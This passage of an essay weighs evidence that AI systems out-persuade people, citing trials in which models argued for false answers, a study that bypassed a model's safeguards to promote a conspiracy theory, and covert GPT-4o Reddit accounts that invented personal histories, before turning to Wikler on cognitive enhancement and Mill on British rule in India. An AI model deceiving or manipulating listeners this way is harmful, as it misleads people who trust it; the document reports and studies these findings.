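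In one of the four experiments, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer. Human advisers persuaded the participant 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the formula gives 66% for people who listened to humans, almost the same as the discerning listener above, and 55% for those who listened to GPT-5.

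The difference between human and AI advisers looks bad for AI, but it was small enough to be due to chance. The human advisers' figures may also reflect the fact that they often had to argue for an answer they had rejected. In those cases they succeeded 74% of the time with true answers and only 26% of the time with false ones. When they argued for the answer they had originally chosen, the figures were 56% and 43%, which works out at 57%, about the same as for GPT-5. These rates are rough because they come from 123 conversations divided four ways. They suggest that the human advisers were bad at defending claims they thought were false, and that the listeners weren't especially good at judging arguments from other people.

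If that is right, the weakness belongs to human listeners generally, and AI removes something that used to compensate for it. A language model instructed to mislead has no such trouble. In the same experiment, GPT-5 never gave up its assigned position in 702 conversations, while human advisers gave up theirs in about 6%.

Listeners did better on subjects they knew something about. Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found that among participants who were 50% confident in their first answer, AI advisers did about equally well arguing for true and false answers. Among those who were 90% confident, the advisers did around 17 percentage points better when arguing for the truth. Confidence mostly protected people who were right, while those who were confidently wrong stayed fairly easy to correct. Mill would hope for this result, but people usually consult an adviser about things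 they are unsure of. They are also often wrong when they feel sure, as participants were in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

In another experiment, each participant had four conversations with an AI that always argued for the wrong answer, then a fifth in which it argued against the correct answer that the participant was most confident about. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, 21% of participants gave in on the fifth question. When they revealed nothing, 48% did. An AI with a perfect record persuaded 38%, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Of the two correctives that Mill relied on, the experience of finding out the answer accounted for most of the correction here, and discussion with the adviser didn't expose it as unreliable.

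Even people who knew that the adviser was often wrong thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead. They were similar to the young children who see a commercial without grasping that someone wants to change their minds, although the adults at least considered the possibility.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that paid people for correct quiz answers and paid human persuaders for success. When the persuader pushed the right answer, people chose it 89% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85% with a human. When the persuader pushed the wrong answer, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. If persuaders push right and wrong answers equally often, these rates imply that 66% of the answers people accept from Claude are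 correct, compared with 71% from humans. These percentages overstate how well people judged the persuaders' advice, because they include questions on which people would have picked the persuader's answer anyway. Still, people with money at stake rejected the false answers more often than not, and Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on.

Mental effort seems to help people resist persuasion more than expertise does. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, while people who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade about it than anyone else. Most adults can make that kind of effort when they want to.

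### Correcting false beliefs, and creating them

The same abilities can make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people who talked to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory reduced their belief in it by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Conspiracy beliefs are a hard case because, on a common view, people on some level want to hold them and facts can't change their minds. The result is therefore good evidence that discussion can correct adults' errors, at least when the system argues for the truth.

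The AI's success may not have depended on its claims being true. Costello and colleagues later reversed the method in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They bypassed a model's safeguards and had it argue for a conspiracy theory to people who were undecided about it, and it persuaded people. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

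Telling a system to persuade can also reduce its accuracy, even if no one asks it to lie. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in which telling chatbots to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. But when GPT-4o was told to present facts rather than, for example, tell stories, the accuracy of its claims fell from roughly 80% to 60%. Treating a large number of facts as a sign of a strong case is sensible with most human speakers, who have to find their facts before presenting them, but it would mislead a listener here.

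People also contribute to the problem by arguing less with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

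If "equal" in Mill's phrase "free and equal discussion" means that both sides can answer back, the discussion was equal, but these participants didn't answer back. They were able to argue, and did so when they thought they were talking to a person. Unlike a child who can't follow an argument, adults who had merely stopped objecting wouldn't need a guardian. Telling them that objecting is worthwhile might be enough.

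### Why the effects are hard to find outside experiments

Tadepalli looked for the influence of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little, though it should be visible somewhere if AI persuades better than champion debaters and any campaign can buy it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and in key races they did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters.

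The election result is weak evidence. A party can lose for many reasons even if its advertising helps a little, and AI-made advertisements don't show how well AI persuades in conversation. The reply rate is more informative because it measures whether people respond at all, which the experiments don't test. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have agreed in advance to sit through a long exchange.

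Simon (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is much easier than getting someone's attention and then changing a settled view. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This would save campaigns money but would hardly give them a new kind of power over voters.

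Linch guesses that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, which he defines broadly to include everything from sales and diplomacy to building relationships and inventing ideologies. He gives the apparent lack of large effects in the world more weight than the experiments, but admits that the question is hard. Trials lag behind the newest systems, so his estimate could be too low.

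In one case he discusses, AI did very well outside the laboratory, contrary to the general pattern. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, did about as well as the top 2% of human users. Some of them invented personal histories, such as being a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. But visitors to that forum come to hear the other side, so the case supports the view that the main limit on persuasion is getting people's attention. The experimental results seem to carry over to settings where people are willing to listen.

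This matters quite a lot for the comparison with childhood, because adults have far more control than children over whom they listen to. They can defend themselves against a text message by ignoring it, but that control protects them less against an assistant they already consult. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to read, or how to treat a rash, is already giving it the attention that a campaign would have to win, and nobody checking election results would notice how the chatbot used that attention.

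### How the gap compares with an adult and a child

All the listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials were adults, so any comparison with children has to be rough. Elite debaters moved listeners 3.6 points further than random laypeople did, and AI's lead over the debaters was a little larger, at 4.6 points. Nobody thinks the gap between laypeople and elite debaters is like the gap between children and adults, or that laypeople need a guardian before meeting an elite debater.

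AI's advantage over people also differs in kind from an adult's advantage over a child. An adult talking to a six-year-old speaks slowly and uses fewer words than usual but keeps the full advantage, because it comes from understanding things that the child can't. When AI was also slowed down and limited to fewer words, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its lead in these trials resembles that of a very well-read opponent who can type instantly.

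The systems' advantage over the experts in these trials is therefore much smaller than an adult's advantage over a child. The systems also only partly meet the definition of a superhuman persuader. They beat the experts on all ten policy issues and with nearly every type of listener, but only in text and among strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that face-to-face conversation might favour humans, and that AI might not beat a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

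Adults come closest to the child's position when the subject is unfamiliar and nobody tells them afterwards whether the advice was right. They may then accept false claims almost as readily as true ones, as they might from a mechanic or a financial adviser. A larger gap could still open, and the clearest sign would be a system that kept its lead over expert humans while writing as slowly and briefly as they do. Researchers could look for this by repeating the slowed-down trial with each new generation of models.

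## Wikler's cognitively enhanced majority

The philosopher Daniel Wikler considered a gap in ability between two groups of people, much larger than the one between today's AI systems and expert persuaders. He imagined that cognitive enhancement had made most of the population far more intelligent, and asked whether this majority could restrict the unenhanced minority for its own good, as societies now restrict some people with intellectual disabilities. Wikler thought it could. The usual objection to his conclusion is weaker when the abler party is a persuader.

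### From the farm to the city

Wikler's *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979) concerns existing restrictions on people with mild intellectual disabilities, for whom the title uses the term of its day. The law in many countries lets someone else manage such a person's money, for example, or undo a contract they have signed. Most other adults accept this but would be outraged if anyone did it to them.

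Presumably the difference is that the restricted people are less able. This might mean that they are much less able than most people around them, in which case a nation of geniuses could restrict average adults on the same ground. Or it might mean that they are less able than daily life requires, which seems to protect average adults unless someone makes daily life harder. Arneson, in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* (2002), credits Wikler's article with first observing that whether a person counts as disabled depends on how well their traits fit the way a society organises its cooperation.

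Wikler returned to the problem in a 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, cites it for the worry that enhancement could extinguish or devalue the rights of unenhanced people. *Future Incompetence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the main passages. Wikler writes that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities often do not seem dull to themselves while they live on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. Their minds are the same in both places, but the city's majority has arranged life to suit itself, so people who managed well on the farm can't manage there.

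From this example he reaches his conclusion in roughly five steps:

1. Whether people are competent depends partly on how difficult their surroundings are.
2. A majority may arrange those surroundings to suit itself. Nobody supposes that the less talented have an inalienable right that rules out every arrangement that disadvantages them.
3. When some people cannot cope, society may restrict them to prevent serious or irreversible harm, while leaving them as much free choice as it safely can.
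4. An enhanced majority would arrange life to suit itself, and adults of normal ability would then be unable to cope.
5. The enhanced majority could therefore restrict them.

Wikler asks whether cognitively enhanced people would be within their rights to take away the rights of everyone else, presumably with humanitarian intent, and answers, "In a word: yes." He also asks whether people should always be suspicious of self-appointed guardians, or whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet".

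*Future Incompetence* treats this as a test for paternalists. Anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies running other people's lives should be willing to have much abler people run theirs. A paternalist who is unwilling could resolve the inconsistency either by accepting rule by the enhanced or by deciding that existing restrictions on people with intellectual disabilities go too far.

*Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* gives some support to the second choice. It criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship laws can give people more freedom while still protecting them as needed. If so, Wikler's argument gives the enhanced less power than it first appears to. They might supervise an ordinary adult's dealings in a bewildering new financial market, but they would have no reason to choose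 her doctor or her husband.

### Two views of competence

On the threshold view, anyone with enough ability to make a decision has full authority over it, even if others are far more able. On the relative view, a person's competence depends on how their abilities compare with those of the people around them.

Suppose that one score could measure how well people make decisions. A woman scores 100, the decisions she faces require 50, and everyone else scores 200 after enhancement. On the threshold view she is competent, well above the cut-off, but she is exactly on the borderline if the relative view sets the cut-off at half of other people's ability.

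| Situation | Her ability | Task demand | Others' ability | Threshold view | Relative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enhancement | 100 | 50 | 100 | Competent | Competent (cut-off 50) |
| Others enhanced | 100 | 50 | 200 | Competent | Borderline (cut-off 100) |
| Others enhanced further | 100 | 50 | 240 | Competent | Incompetent (cut-off 120) |
| Others enhanced, tasks harder | 100 | 120 | 200 | Incompetent | Borderline (cut-off 100) |

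The third row counts against the relative view. The woman is as capable as before and her tasks are no harder, yet she loses authority over her own life because her neighbours improved. The relative view also does badly when tasks change. If the demand rose to 250, nobody could meet it, but everyone with a score of 200 would still count as competent.

The last row is a problem for the threshold view. The woman has not changed from the first row, but she now fails the test because the tasks require 120. If other people made the tasks harder, they have made her incompetent.

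No one can simply measure the demand, either. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, separates the degree of ability a person has, which is a matter of fact, from the moral judgement that this degree is enough to give her authority over a particular kind of decision. A person may be able to decide what to eat but not how to manage an estate.

Many accounts also make the standard depend on risk. *Ditching decision-making capacity* says that on the standard medical account, a patient either has capacity or lacks it, the threshold depends on risk, and having capacity gives the patient authority. Roberts (2018) defends a similar approach based on a person's capacity to acquire knowledge, to choose effective means to her ends, and to form and revise a plan for her life. The riskier the decision, the more of these capacities she needs. The woman in the example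 might need 50 to choose a holiday and 120 to sell her house.

Den Hartogh discusses Mark Wicclair's objection that such standards can make a patient competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Den Hartogh agrees that this can't be right. Competence matters because it gives someone authority over a choice, which includes both accepting and refusing. He thinks the standard can still vary with risk, as long as it applies to the choice as a whole.

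Protecting people from AI persuaders by declaring them incompetent would remove their authority to refuse an AI system's offer as well as their authority to accept it. Someone else would have to make both decisions for a customer whose only problem may be that she says yes too easily.

### The liberal reply

Classical liberals can answer Wikler by adopting the threshold view. Under liberalism, competent adults may protect people who can't decide for themselves, but nobody has authority over an adult who can. Adults of normal ability would therefore keep their civil liberties however clever their neighbours became. This is in the spirit of Mill, who defended adults' liberty even though he thought most of them judged difficult questions poorly.

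The reply fits existing practice very well. A brilliant economist can't take over her neighbour's bank account just because she would invest the money better. The reply also deals with Wikler's enhanced majority, as long as its members are merely more capable than everyone else, as in the second and third rows of the table.

But a liberal still has to explain why the threshold is where it is, which den Hartogh argues is surprisingly difficult. If all that matters is that people govern themselves, then anyone who can tell the options apart and choose between them should have authority, including nearly everyone with a mild intellectual disability. Actual standards are higher, presumably because people also care about the harm that bad decisions do to those who make them.

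Once harm counts, the simplest rule is to give people authority when there is more reason to trust their judgement of their own interests than anyone else's. That rule brings back the relative view. An ordinary adult is usually the best judge of her own interests, but if others were enhanced, an enhanced neighbour might often be a better one. She would then lose her authority even though her ability and the tasks she faced had stayed the same.

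Den Hartogh rejects the simple rule. He says that self-government has value of its own and that a person's standing in society depends on it. These reasons don't weaken when other people become more intelligent, so they are the kind a liberal needs. They also apply to people with intellectual disabilities. A liberal who relies on them must therefore accept that a poor decision alone doesn't justify restricting such people, which seems a reasonable concession for the sake of consistency.

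He himself proposes dropping the threshold and openly weighing how able the person is, how much harm she risks, how much the decision matters to her own values, and how invasive the interference would be. On this approach, better judgement would give the enhanced some reason to interfere, but rarely a sufficient one. For example, they might require ordinary adults to wear a new kind of safety helmet, but they would need a much stronger justification to choose those adults' careers.

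### Whether greater ability brings higher status

Some philosophers have asked whether enhancement would put people in a higher moral category. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed those of ordinary humans by more than ordinary humans exceed the most capable animals. He considers whether killing one of them would be harder to justify. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if that is the only way to save about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. McMahan finds it not implausible that saving 900 supra-persons would justify killing an ordinary person, or that justifying the killing of a supra-person would require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

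Allen Buchanan, whom McMahan quotes, replies that someone with more of the characteristics that make someone a person would be an enhanced person, but would have no higher status than anyone else. People already differ greatly in these characteristics, and few conclude that the cleverest have a higher status.

McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about this, but thinks enhancement might also create new kinds of capacities. For example, a supra-person might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from her own point of view, which could make her a better moral agent than anyone can now be through empathy. McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that the only important threshold should lie just below human beings, though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also rejects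 Buchanan's reply.

Even if Buchanan is right about moral status, he has not answered Wikler. People with mild intellectual disabilities have the same moral status as everyone else, but societies still restrict some of them. Guardianship is compatible with equal status because equal status means that their interests count equally, and a guardian is supposed to act in their interests. Adults of normal ability could likewise be the moral equals of the enhanced and still be found incompetent.

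Higher moral status would not establish a right to rule, either. It would take more to justify sacrificing a supra-person, but that would not entitle her to decide what an ordinary person reads or buys. The same would be true of an AI system, whatever its moral status.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes a danger closer to Wikler's. Ordinary adults already run political systems that are too complex for some people with cognitive disabilities and that legally exclude children. By the same reasoning, one might think superenhanced beings could set up a far more sophisticated system, even if no ordinary human could participate effectively.

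Unlike Wikler's guardians, the superenhanced need not be acting for the good of the people they exclude and may simply want a better system for themselves. Children are a less apt comparison than people with severe cognitive disabilities, because children grow up and get the vote. But political systems usually exclude people with severe cognitive disabilities because they cannot take part in any workable system, whereas ordinary adults could take part in the one that the superenhanced had abolished.

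Douglas points out that the mere existence of such beings might make it permissible to do things to ordinary people that were previously wrong, and that this might itself be a harm. He doesn't think this is a conclusive objection to enhancement, because enhancement could also benefit the unenhanced, for example by speeding up science. But if making people easier to exclude or restrict is a harm, then Mill's liberty principle does not protect those who do it.

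It is also uncertain whether the enhanced would make good guardians. Douglas mentions that they might become too different from ordinary people to sympathise with them. Jefferson and colleagues are more hopeful and argue that some enhancements could strengthen civic virtues such as tolerance and solidarity. Adults who had taken an enhancing drug would at least remember life before it, unlike people engineered to be enhanced from birth.

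### Who may make life harder

Much of Wikler's argument depends on the majority's right to arrange life as it likes. He defends this right by denying that the less talented have an inalienable right against every arrangement that disadvantages them. He is surely correct, since such a right would forbid even tax forms, which disadvantage people who find them hard to complete. But the less talented could still have a strong claim against some arrangements, and Wikler needs to show that those of the enhanced majority's city are not among them.

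Arneson's article discusses *From Chance to Choice* (2000), in which Wikler, Buchanan, Dan Brock and Norman Daniels treat this question more fully. They call a society's main economic, political and educational institutions its dominant cooperative scheme. People with fewer abilities have an interest in a scheme they can join. Everyone also has an interest in the most productive scheme they can take part in effectively, and for abler people this may be one that leaves others out. The book does not say how to balance the two interests, but tentatively suggests first bringing as many people as possible up to a good enough level of participation.

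Arneson thinks there is no non-arbitrary level at which participation becomes good enough. He would instead compare how much each arrangement improves people's lives, giving extra weight to gains and losses for the worse off. Suppose that a redesign would benefit 900 enhanced people by 10 units each and harm 100 unenhanced people by 60 units each. The benefits total 9,000 and the losses 6,000, so the redesign looks worthwhile if everyone counts equally. It stops looking worthwhile once losses to the unenhanced count for more than one and a half times as much as gains to the enhanced. If they count double, for example, they come to 12,000. Arneson admits that he doesn't know the right weight, but his approach at least makes clear what the two sides would disagree about.

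He also objects to treating the matter as one large decision, since most real choices are small adjustments to a scheme. The enhanced could, for example, build their city and still keep a bank counter where someone explains things slowly.

Ordinary life can also become harder without an enhanced majority. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* suggests that advanced societies demand more and more cognitive capacity, while their ageing populations may have less of it. An old man who ran a shop for forty years may be unable to get into his bank account after the branch closes and the bank moves everything to an app. It would be odd to conclude that he needs a guardian when he could manage his account by phone.

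*Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar 2025) considers a decent liberal democracy with an enhanced elite and a vast underclass of ordinary people. If the ordinary people kept their votes, they could stop the elite from redesigning everything around itself, whereas Wikler's unenhanced minority would always be outvoted. Adults facing AI persuaders are in this respect better placed than Wikler's minority because AI systems don't vote, though a good enough persuader might not need a vote if it could influence how people use theirs.

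### When a persuader raises the demand

Crossing a road requires about the same ability whoever else is in town. In a contest, the ability a person needs depends on the opponent. For example, a cleverer dealer makes it harder to sell a used car at a fair price.

Judging an argument can become a contest if the speaker wants agreement whether or not agreeing is good for the listener. Suppose that such a persuader raises the ability needed to judge its arguments to 60% of its own. If it scores 200, the woman who scores 100 needs 120, so she is no longer competent to judge them. She could still judge the arguments of persuaders who score up to about 167. For this kind of task, the threshold view gives the same result as a relative view with a cut-off at 60% of the persuader's ability.

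A defender of the threshold view therefore can't just say that adults remain competent however good AI becomes. Adults remain competent at tasks whose difficulty stays the same, but a persuader can change how hard it is to judge what it says. The ability gap alone does not make judging harder. A surgeon who scores 200 and wants the patient to understand the operation will make the decision easier, and an honest AI system could do the same.

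The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a system might demand more of listeners by making more claims than they can check. Listeners were no more capable when they talked to the slowed-down AI that had lost its lead, so their position improved entirely because the AI had changed.

This differs from Wikler's city. The city is difficult because its banks and hospitals are complicated, and people who can use them benefit from that complexity. A persuader that buries a listener in claims may be making her task harder because that gets her to agree. If so, she faces the difficulty without sharing in any benefit, and the majority's interest in a productive society does not excuse the persuader.

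Because competence depends on the task, she may still be competent to decide whether to have the conversation. Refusing to talk to a car dealer takes much less skill than bargaining with one. But to make that decision, she has to know that the other party is trying to persuade her, and most of the people who chose a sponsored book after talking to Salvi and colleagues' chatbot had not noticed its bias.

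If a persuader has made a listener incompetent by raising the demand, there is a good case for restricting the persuader rather than the listener. Lowering the demand from 120 to 80 restores her competence at once, without anyone having to examine her or decide for her. Restricting her would leave the cause in place, and the persuader could do the same to the next listener. It would also reward raising the demand, since a company could deprive its customers of authority by making its own product harder to resist.

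One objection is that listeners, like the smokers in Dworkin's example, can protect themselves, which makes it harder to justify restricting someone else for their benefit. This may well be true of a listener who knows what she is dealing with and can easily leave. But a listener whose judgement the speaker has overwhelmed is more like someone living downwind of a factory, because she has lost the ability she would have used to protect herself.

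A more serious difficulty is that honest speakers can be hard to judge too. A rule against being hard to judge would silence a physicist with a correct but very technical argument along with the swindler. The rule would have to cover only the difficulty that a speaker adds to the subject. A regulator could ask whether the speaker could have made the same case in a form the listener was able to check, for instance more slowly or with fewer claims at a time. Even this might deprive listeners of useful claims, because the slowed-down AI in the trials made far fewer checkable ones.

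There may also be no single party to restrict. If a hundred assistants each make life slightly harder to understand, the result is closer to the general complexity of city life than to a fraud, and rules would have to cover all the assistants or give people more help. Rules may be impossible to enforce against an anonymous operator in another country. Some restriction on the listener could then be justified, but it need not treat her as generally incompetent. For example, her bank could hold a large transfer until the next day, after the conversation has ended, and still leave the decision to her.

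## Mill on British rule in India

Wikler's enhanced majority is imaginary, but the East India Company actually ruled millions of adults and claimed to do so for their own good. It began as a London trading company and came to govern much of India. Mill worked for it for 35 years and defended its rule by extending the maturity exception from children to whole peoples.

### Peoples in their "nonage"

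Directly after excluding children in *On Liberty*, Mill also excludes societies "in which the race itself may be considered as in its nonage" ("nonage" is a legal term for being under age). He thinks such societies find it so hard to start progressing that a ruler who wants to improve them may use any means that works. He considers despotism legitimate there if the ruler aims to improve the people and the means actually achieve this. Until people can learn from free and equal discussion, he thinks they can only obey "an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they are so fortunate as to find one".

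Akbar ruled much of India in the late sixteenth century, and Charlemagne ruled much of western Europe around the year 800. They are odd models for temporary rule that is supposed to prepare people to govern themselves, since neither prepared his subjects to do so and each left his throne to a son.

The condition about results is the stricter of the two because good intentions don't satisfy it, but nobody can apply it in advance. A ruler ten years into a thirty-year programme can always say the improvement is still coming. Even if life does get better, someone has to judge whether it would have improved without him.

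In another 1859 essay, part of which was later reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, Mill says that barbarians have no rights as a nation, except to treatment that will fit them to become one "at the earliest possible period".

### Mill's plan for governing India

*Mill on India* (Moir, 1990) describes Mill's career at the East India Company. His father, who had written a history of British India and held a senior post at the Company, got him a job there in 1823, when he was seventeen. Mill drafted despatches, the long letters in which the Company instructed its governments in India, and eventually ran the office that produced them. Governing became the Company's main business after it lost its last commercial functions in 1833. Mill retired in 1858, when Parliament took away the Company's power to govern after a large rebellion in India.

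The chapter *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State* in Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) divides Britain's large possessions into two groups. Mill considers those in America and Australia ready for representative government, while India is "still at a great distance from that state". He thinks foreign rule over India is legitimate if it does more than any other government would to help the people advance. He argues that a good native despot is a rare accident, but that a more civilised nation ought to be able to supply good rulers constantly. He does not expect any nation to do this perfectly, but he calls rulers who don't even try "selfish usurpers".

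Mill admits that foreign rulers are badly placed to govern. They do not share the people's feelings and cannot tell how a law will look to them. They depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and they tend to think that "the servilely submissive are the trustworthy".

Mill doesn't expect British voters to correct these mistakes. He argues that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, but that responsibility to somebody else is as likely to do harm as good. English settlers in India have friends and newspapers at home, and rich Indian landholders can find advocates in Parliament, but "the silent myriads obtain none". His remedy is a permanent body of trained officials who owe a duty only to the governed and have little to gain from ruling badly. Ministers could inspect its work and veto its decisions. Mill had in mind the Company, which Parliament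 had removed from power three years earlier.

### Critics and defenders

Uday Singh Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), locates the fault in Mill's liberalism itself. According to Tunick's *Tolerant Imperialism* (2006), Mehta argues that Mill treats Indians' way of life as provisional, something for enlightened guides to correct and complete, and never considers that Indians might already have a full life of their own. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), report that Mehta also objects to Mill letting "collective histories" settle what rights individuals have. An Indian lawyer might reason as well as any lawyer in London and still lack the protection of the liberty principle because of where Mill placed India on a scale of progress.

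Jennifer Pitts's criticism in *A Turn to Empire* (2005) is more about evidence. She argues that Mill offered only a rough contrast between barbarous and civilised societies, without analysing how any society develops, and that he avoided "the question of whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse" (quoted in Chiu and Taylor). If that is the whole problem, Mill could have kept his principle and studied the facts more carefully. On Mehta's account, more facts would not have helped, because Mill would have judged them all by comparison with Europe.

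Chiu and Taylor reply to Pitts that Mill did have a theory of development, which they reconstruct from his books on government and economics. In this theory, people first learn obedience and steady work, and Mill thought even slavery might be justified to teach these at the very earliest stage. The ruler then replaces personal commands with general laws. Peasants get secure land at a fixed rent, so they profit from planning and saving. Later, people learn to resist local tyrants and to think of themselves as one nation, and their representatives advise the ruler before holding any power themselves. Eventually the people no longer need the ruler, and his rule is legitimate only if it leads to that point.

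This is a good answer to the charge that Mill had no theory, but it does not explain why any ruler would follow the theory. Chiu and Taylor concede that Mill says little about this. He hints that rulers may have to give their subjects power in order to defeat rivals, and otherwise he trusts in disinterested officials. Mill wanted to choose those officials by competitive examination, which Chiu and Taylor point out can find clever people but not necessarily unselfish ones.

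Tunick defends the kind of rule Mill had in mind. He argues that Mill used "despotism" to mean government without the people's consent, not arbitrary power. Mill protested, for example, when the governor of Jamaica had people flogged and executed under martial law in 1865. The rule Mill defended in India would protect legal rights, leave Indians' religions alone, and teach Indians to govern themselves, though Tunick accepts that Mill did not expect them to do so any time soon. Tunick also distinguishes this rule from the one most historians describe, under which the Company's rice monopolies contributed to a famine in 1770 that killed a third of the people of Bengal.

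The two defences conflict over Mill's remark in *On Liberty* that he knows of no community with a right to force another to be civilised. Tunick applies this to India. Chiu and Taylor point out that Mill was writing about the Mormons, whom he considered open to persuasion. Their reading is easier to reconcile with his defence of despotism, but that defence then depends on whether Indians were open to persuasion too.

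Mill's own evidence suggests that many Indians were capable of being improved by discussion. He told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that Indians already handled almost all trials of first instance in the provinces of Bengal and Agra, subject to appeal to Europeans. Judges have to hear both sides and decide between them. Mill could reply that these judges were an educated minority and that his exception applied to whole peoples. But he did not make a judge's abilities a condition of liberty for the English.

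### Women and apparent incapacity

In *The Subjection of Women*, published ten years after *On Liberty*, Mill attacked the legal subordination of women to men. He rejected the claim that women's nature suited them to their position, arguing that nobody could know the nature of either sex while people had only seen the two in their present relation. What people called women's nature was, he wrote, "an eminently artificial thing", the result of repressing some abilities and overdeveloping others. If men have kept a woman out of business all her life, her ignorance of it doesn't show that she couldn't learn it.

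The same argument seems to apply to India. Mill believed that Indians had lived under despots long before the British arrived, so despotism could have caused any passivity he saw in them.

Mill's defenders can answer that he never claimed the incapacity was inborn. Someone who was never taught to read can't read a contract, even if she could have learned. This is a fair reply, but it makes Mill's remedy harder to justify. If despotism had made people passive, he needed a strong reason to expect more despotism to make them active, especially since his remedy for women was to end their subordination.

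Chiu and Taylor raise a related puzzle. Mill thought men in general were unfit to have power over their wives, although husbands often love their wives and share their interests. Colonial officials might neither love the people they ruled nor share their interests, yet Mill trusted them with more power.

### A judge with an interest in the verdict

The Indian case is more useful as a warning about letting the stronger party judge who is immature than as proof that every such judgment is wrong. Small children are immature, and a large gap between adults and an AI system could also be real.

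Mill knew that power distorts moral judgement. A few pages before he excludes backward societies, he says that wherever one class is dominant, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests and "its feelings of class superiority". His examples include the relations between planters and slaves and between men and women.

The East India Company's power and Mill's salary both depended on the belief that Indians were not ready to rule themselves. In 1858 Mill wrote the Company's petition against its own abolition, calling its government "one of the most beneficent in act, ever known among mankind". He may well have believed it. In unpublished notes that the Victorian Web quotes, he says that India is "by general admission" unable to run its affairs through representatives. He doesn't say who had admitted this, and he says in the same passage that Indians were less able than colonists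 to make their voice heard.

Some of Mill's reasons for excluding Indians had nothing to do with their abilities. He told the committee in 1852 that if Indians controlled the army, it would be impossible "to maintain British ascendency there", which was a reason to keep even the most capable Indians out of command.

It was also unclear what Indians could have done to prove him wrong. According to Tunick, Mill thought representative government would fail among people who had not learned obedience and among people who were too passive. Either rebellion or submission could therefore seem to show that Indians were not ready for it. An examiner could likewise judge an adult too easily led if she accepts what a chatbot tells her, and unable to learn from evidence if she rejects it.

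British rule could also keep Indians from gaining the experience they supposedly lacked. Mill wanted senior officials to start at the bottom of the civil service. Yet in 1852 he advised against admitting Indians to the regular service while the British considered them unfit for its highest posts, because it would be invidious to let them in and then stop their promotion. He preferred to appoint qualified Indians to particular posts from outside the service. This opened some good jobs to them but kept them off the usual route to senior posts. The policy also fits badly with his view, which Chiu and Taylor quote, that "mental faculties will be most developed where they are most exercised".

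### What a fair test would need

Adults whose maturity is in question have no equivalent of a child's eighteenth birthday, a fixed date that parents can't postpone. A fair test of their maturity would therefore need substitutes: a standard that nobody can change afterwards, a judge who gains nothing from the result, and a date on which any restriction ends unless someone proves again that it is necessary.

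Mill's conditions are incomplete. His standard is the capacity to learn from discussion, but he gives no way to measure it, and his theory of development adds obedience, prudence, national feeling and other requirements. He gives no end date beyond "the earliest possible period", and British rule lasted until 1947. He had good reasons to distrust ministers and voters to judge when Indians were ready. His trained officials had less to gain from exploiting Indians than the settlers did, but many would have lost their careers by finding that Indians were ready.

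A time limit on power is not much use unless someone independent decides whether to renew it. Parliament reconsidered the Company's powers about every twenty years and renewed them in 1813, 1833 and 1853. In a June 1853 debate, recorded in UK Parliament's *Government of India Bill Adjourned*, one speaker complained about the witnesses a committee had heard when it examined the system of government. All eighteen who testified on the question had worked for, or had some connection with, the Company's directors or the government board that supervised them. The committee gave the system qualified approval.

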